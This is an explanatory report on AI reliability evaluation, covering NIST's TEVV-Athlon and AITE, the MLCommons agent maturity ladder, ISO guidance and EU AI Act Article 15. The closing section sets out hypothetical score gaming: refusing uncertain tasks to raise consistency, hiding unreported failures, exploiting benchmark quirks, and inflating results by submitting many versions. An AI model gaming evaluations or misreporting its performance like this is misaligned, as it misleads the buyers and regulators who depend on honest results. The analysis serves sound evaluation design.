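A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), would standardise only the method of designing an assessment. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation follows four stages to build an assessment from its own objectives. The assessment is a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

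For the parking agent, an event might be a week of realistic requests and a tool might be software that compares refunds with the fines register. The blocks could be wrong payments and waiting times. A hospital could use the same method with old scans as its event and radiologists' readings as its tool. Both assessments would be well documented, but their results would share no measurement unless the organisations deliberately chose one.

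NIST intends this flexibility, and wants the framework to cover everything from simple statistical models to agents. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates US standards, presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period closed on October 6, 2026. NIST is also preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text for standards organisations to build on. It will also start from requirements that each organisation sets for itself.

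### NIST's blind tests

NIST is also running tests itself. In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), one group of participants supplies private datasets with a task to perform on them, and another supplies models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the questions. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a planned public leaderboard that will list the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result.

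In July 2026, AITE was at a very early stage, with three tests and results from a single model. All three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST eventually wants AITE to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. In the early phases it will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so fields with tidy data and clear answers may get tests first.

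If NIST accepted old scans into the programme from the hospital that uses the diagnostic model, the hospital would learn how leading models perform on images like its own without having to publish the data or build a testing system. The results would rank those models only on that task. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that results on the current tasks may not resemble results on new ones. NIST expects that many more datasets might make some generalisation possible, though only in some circumstances.

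### The MLCommons ladder

MLCommons, an industry association that runs shared AI benchmarks, has a more ambitious plan for agents. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani et al., 2025) proposes a series of levels that an agent moves up separately for each task.

| Level | What an agent has to show |
|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Research tests suggest that it may be able to do the task |
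| R1, capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its intended tasks |
| R3a, confidential | It protects private information |
| R3b, controlled | It gets consent for important actions, and the user can stop it |
| R3c, robust | It copes with unusual circumstances, errors and uncertainty |
| R4, secure | It resists attackers and people who want to misuse it |
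| R5, reliable | It explains its actions, is predictable and meets the remaining requirements |

"Reliable" comes last because R5 covers whatever the lower levels leave out. An agent that reached it would have met every requirement that MLCommons considered important enough to test. This is much broader than failure-free operation, and McGregor and colleagues don't use the term consistently, since they also define reliability as risk expressed over time and say that an agent must meet "reliability thresholds" at each level. A buyer could easily assume that an R3 agent is unreliable, when MLCommons may not have tested it for R5.

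#### Testing fewer tasks

Agents may do thousands of different jobs, and a trustworthy test of each job at each level of the ladder would take an enormous amount of work. McGregor and colleagues designed the ladder to reduce that work. MLCommons would develop a laborious test only when results from an easier one suggest that some product is nearly ready for it, since few buyers care whether an agent keeps information confidential if it can't do the job.

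A hypothetical example shows how many benchmarks this could save. Testing 1,000 tasks at all seven levels above R0 would require 7,000 benchmarks. Suppose that research tests show promising agents for only 100 tasks, and that agents pass R1 for 40 of those tasks, R2 for 20, all three parts of R3 for 10, and R4 for five. MLCommons would then need 100 + 40 + 60 + 10 + 5 = 215 benchmarks.

The first filter relies on existing research benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues accept that a high score may mislead, because an agent can exploit quirks of a test, but they treat a low score as good evidence that agents can't do the task. That inference is too strong, because wrong answer keys like those in τ-bench's original airline tasks can make a capable agent fail. The triage could then delay a test for a product that is ready.

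#### The first results

The first version reports real results for four jobs, all at R0. For the first three, the score is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds four times in a row.

| Job | What the agent does | Ready for an R1 test in December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | Books and changes flights under an airline's rules | No |
| Retail orders | Changes, cancels and returns orders for an online shop | No |
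| Phone support | Diagnoses faults while the customer also operates the phone | No |
| Vending machine | Orders stock, sets prices and runs a small business | Possibly |

For phone support, McGregor and colleagues say that a failure in at least one of four interactions was still too likely. If all four runs must succeed, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run of every task would score only 41%, and it would need about a 97.4% chance to score 90%. Consistency therefore already decides whether an agent gets past the lowest level, although predictability is officially part of the top level.

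The vending-machine score is a percentage of a $10,000 profit target. McGregor and colleagues call the target arbitrary and say that much larger profits are possible, so the score can't be compared with the other three. They also note that results varied extremely between runs, and that small misunderstandings sometimes led to long chains of errors. A good average profit could therefore hide runs in which the business failed.

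These verdicts are a year old, and agents have improved a lot since then. McGregor and colleagues expected some to qualify for R1 soon. The document describes the decision to move an agent from R0 to R1 as qualitative and gives no numerical pass mark. That is sensible for a first version, but it means outsiders can't yet tell which current agents would qualify.

If the ladder succeeds, buyers of agents for different jobs could use the same terms. A city could ask whether its parking agent is "bounded" and "confidential", and a car dealer could ask the same about its own agent. But MLCommons would set the tests separately for each task, so two agents at R3 could have quite different failure rates. The levels describe which kinds of question an agent has passed. A scale for how often it fails would need a further agreement.

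### Thresholds in standards and law

ISO/IEC TR 42106 starts from the idea that target values should differ between systems. In "differentiated benchmarking", the choice of which qualities to test, and how high to set the target for each, depends on how complex the system is and how its use could affect people. The report compares two companies that estimate people's disposable income. One uses a simple formula to choose advertisements, where a mistake shows someone the wrong advertisement. The other uses a large neural network to decide on housing loans, where a mistake may deprive a family of a home.

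The document examines whether existing management frameworks could guide these choices, and works through three cases: recommending on-the-job training, recognising what a user wants, and generating treatment plans for patients. It is a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs readers without setting requirements. It moved to the publication stage in February 2026, after a vote on the final draft.

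An organisation can reasonably set different targets for different systems. The city should probably demand more of a diagnostic model than of a parking agent, and setting separate targets could spare small vendors some pointless testing. But "passed" will then mean different things for the two systems. A buyer who sees only that both passed would know that each met its own target and would have no basis for ranking them.

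Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It doesn't set a numerical threshold for any of these. Providers must state each system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests measures such as backup systems.

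Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies that specialise in measurement. It doesn't create a common test, so one provider could declare an AUROC and another a task success rate, and both might comply. Public figures with named metrics would still be better than the vague claims the city received from its vendors.

If the city were in the EU, the Act would also treat its three systems differently from one another. Under the text adopted in 2024, a diagnostic model is high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Road vehicles are mainly subject to separate approval rules, and an agent that only refunds parking fines may not count as high-risk. Article 15 might therefore apply directly only to the diagnostic model.

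Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a provider's system is presumed to comply if the provider follows them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, but missed the original 2025 deadline. The Act's 2024 text set starting dates of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, partly because the standards were late, the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. The European Parliament and the Council had to approve the change, so providers should check the dates in the Act as amended.

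The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models. The International Network notes that it requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. These requirements apply to the quality of the test, so a model could still fail a test that meets all of them.

### Common metrics or tailored tests?

Supporters of common metrics want results that buyers and regulators can compare. McGregor and colleagues complain that organisations now use such different benchmarks, methods and metrics that products are nearly impossible to compare, and that auditors and regulators have no shared criteria to apply. Common tests also save effort. If 50 cities are considering the same parking agent, one good public test is cheaper than 50 private ones, and a small city may not have the staff to run its own.

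A regulator needs a common measure of reliability before it can set a minimum level. Without a common measure, each vendor can report the metric that makes its system look best.

The argument for tailored tests is that a common metric includes someone's judgement about which errors matter. The International Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one company may worry most about missing strong candidates and another about interviewing weak ones. The first company would care more about *recall*, the share of strong applicants that the software lets through, and the second about *precision*, the share of those let through who are strong. The F1 score combines the two.

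| Filter | Applicants let through | Strong applicants among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 95 | 95% | 32% | 0.48 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 70% | 88% | 0.78 |

If a standard required F1, filter B would score much higher than filter A. But a company with plenty of interviewers and a shortage of good applicants should choose A, which misses only five strong candidates, compared with 30 for B. A standard could require both recall and precision, so that companies could still compare the filters and make their own choice. People therefore disagree most about single scores and pass marks. Few people are worse off if vendors report several agreed metrics and say how they ran the tests.

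The two sides also have different decisions in mind. A common test helps a buyer choose between two parking agents, even if it is slightly unrealistic, because both agents face the same tasks. But a buyer deciding whether to let one agent issue refunds alone needs a test that resembles the office's own requests. McGregor and colleagues see public benchmarks as a way to shortlist a few products, which the buyer then tests in its own setting. That seems the most practical way to combine the two kinds of test, although it helps only where several products do the same job.

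Advanced general-purpose models complicate this division. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has argued for separate guidance for such models. This would be useful in practice because NIST's tailored method starts from an organisation's objectives, but the developer of a general model doesn't know whether customers will use it for refunds, medical notes or chemistry. The developer has to test broad abilities and dangerous uses before any particular application exists.

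Separate guidance has a drawback for buyers. The parking agent's vendor would probably build it on a general model, so the city would receive separate results for the model and the finished agent. Good results for the model can't replace tests of the agent. The Forum represents companies whose models the guidance would cover. That doesn't make the technical argument wrong, but it is a reason to involve buyers and independent evaluators in writing the guidance.

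### Improving the score without improving the system

Any metric that affects sales or approval gives developers a reason to raise their scores in the easiest way. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with an invented agent, InventoryAI, which its developer has trained heavily on a research benchmark for running small shops. It does well on that benchmark but fails the independent test at R1. Another invented agent, CarLogic, refuses anything outside car sales, as its developer intended, and so scores badly on the shop benchmark.

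Several reliability metrics also have shortcuts. The agent in the first row below starts out succeeding every time on half of its tasks, failing every time on a tenth, and having an even chance of success on the rest.

| Metric | Before | After | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 1.00 | Made the agent refuse every task with an even chance, so accuracy fell from 70% to 50% |
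| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 1.00 | Let accuracy on the original wording fall from 90% to 81%, with accuracy on reworded tasks still at 81% |
| Logged failures per 1,000 conversations | 50 | 10 | Stopped counting wrong answers that no customer had reported |

The first change might be a real improvement if clerks handle the refused tasks and wrong answers are expensive. The other two help nobody. Publishing accuracy next to consistency and robustness would expose the first two changes, and a published definition of failure would expose the third. This is a strong argument against a standard that reduces reliability to one number.

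Secret questions, as in AITE, prevent developers from training on the test, but a developer can still get a high score by luck if it submits many versions of a model. Suppose it submits 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, to a hidden test of 400 questions. The standard error of each score is two percentage points, and if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. Limiting the number of submissions, or retesting the top scorer on new questions, would remove most of this advantage.

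Optimising for a metric can also help. McGregor and colleagues expect useful agents to appear only after someone has measured the right things, because developers work towards scoring well on tests. If a test closely resembles the job, an agent trained to do well on it will probably do the job better too. For instance, a test that injects realistic timeouts gives developers a reason to build agents that can handle them.

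MLCommons plans to share only some details of its benchmarks and to replace the data periodically. This should make shortcuts less useful, but it makes results from different years harder to compare. If scores fall from 90% to 84% after the questions change, the agents may have relied on familiar material or the new questions may be harder. Testers can check by running both sets on an older agent whose developer had seen neither. If its score also falls by about six points, the new questions are probably harder.
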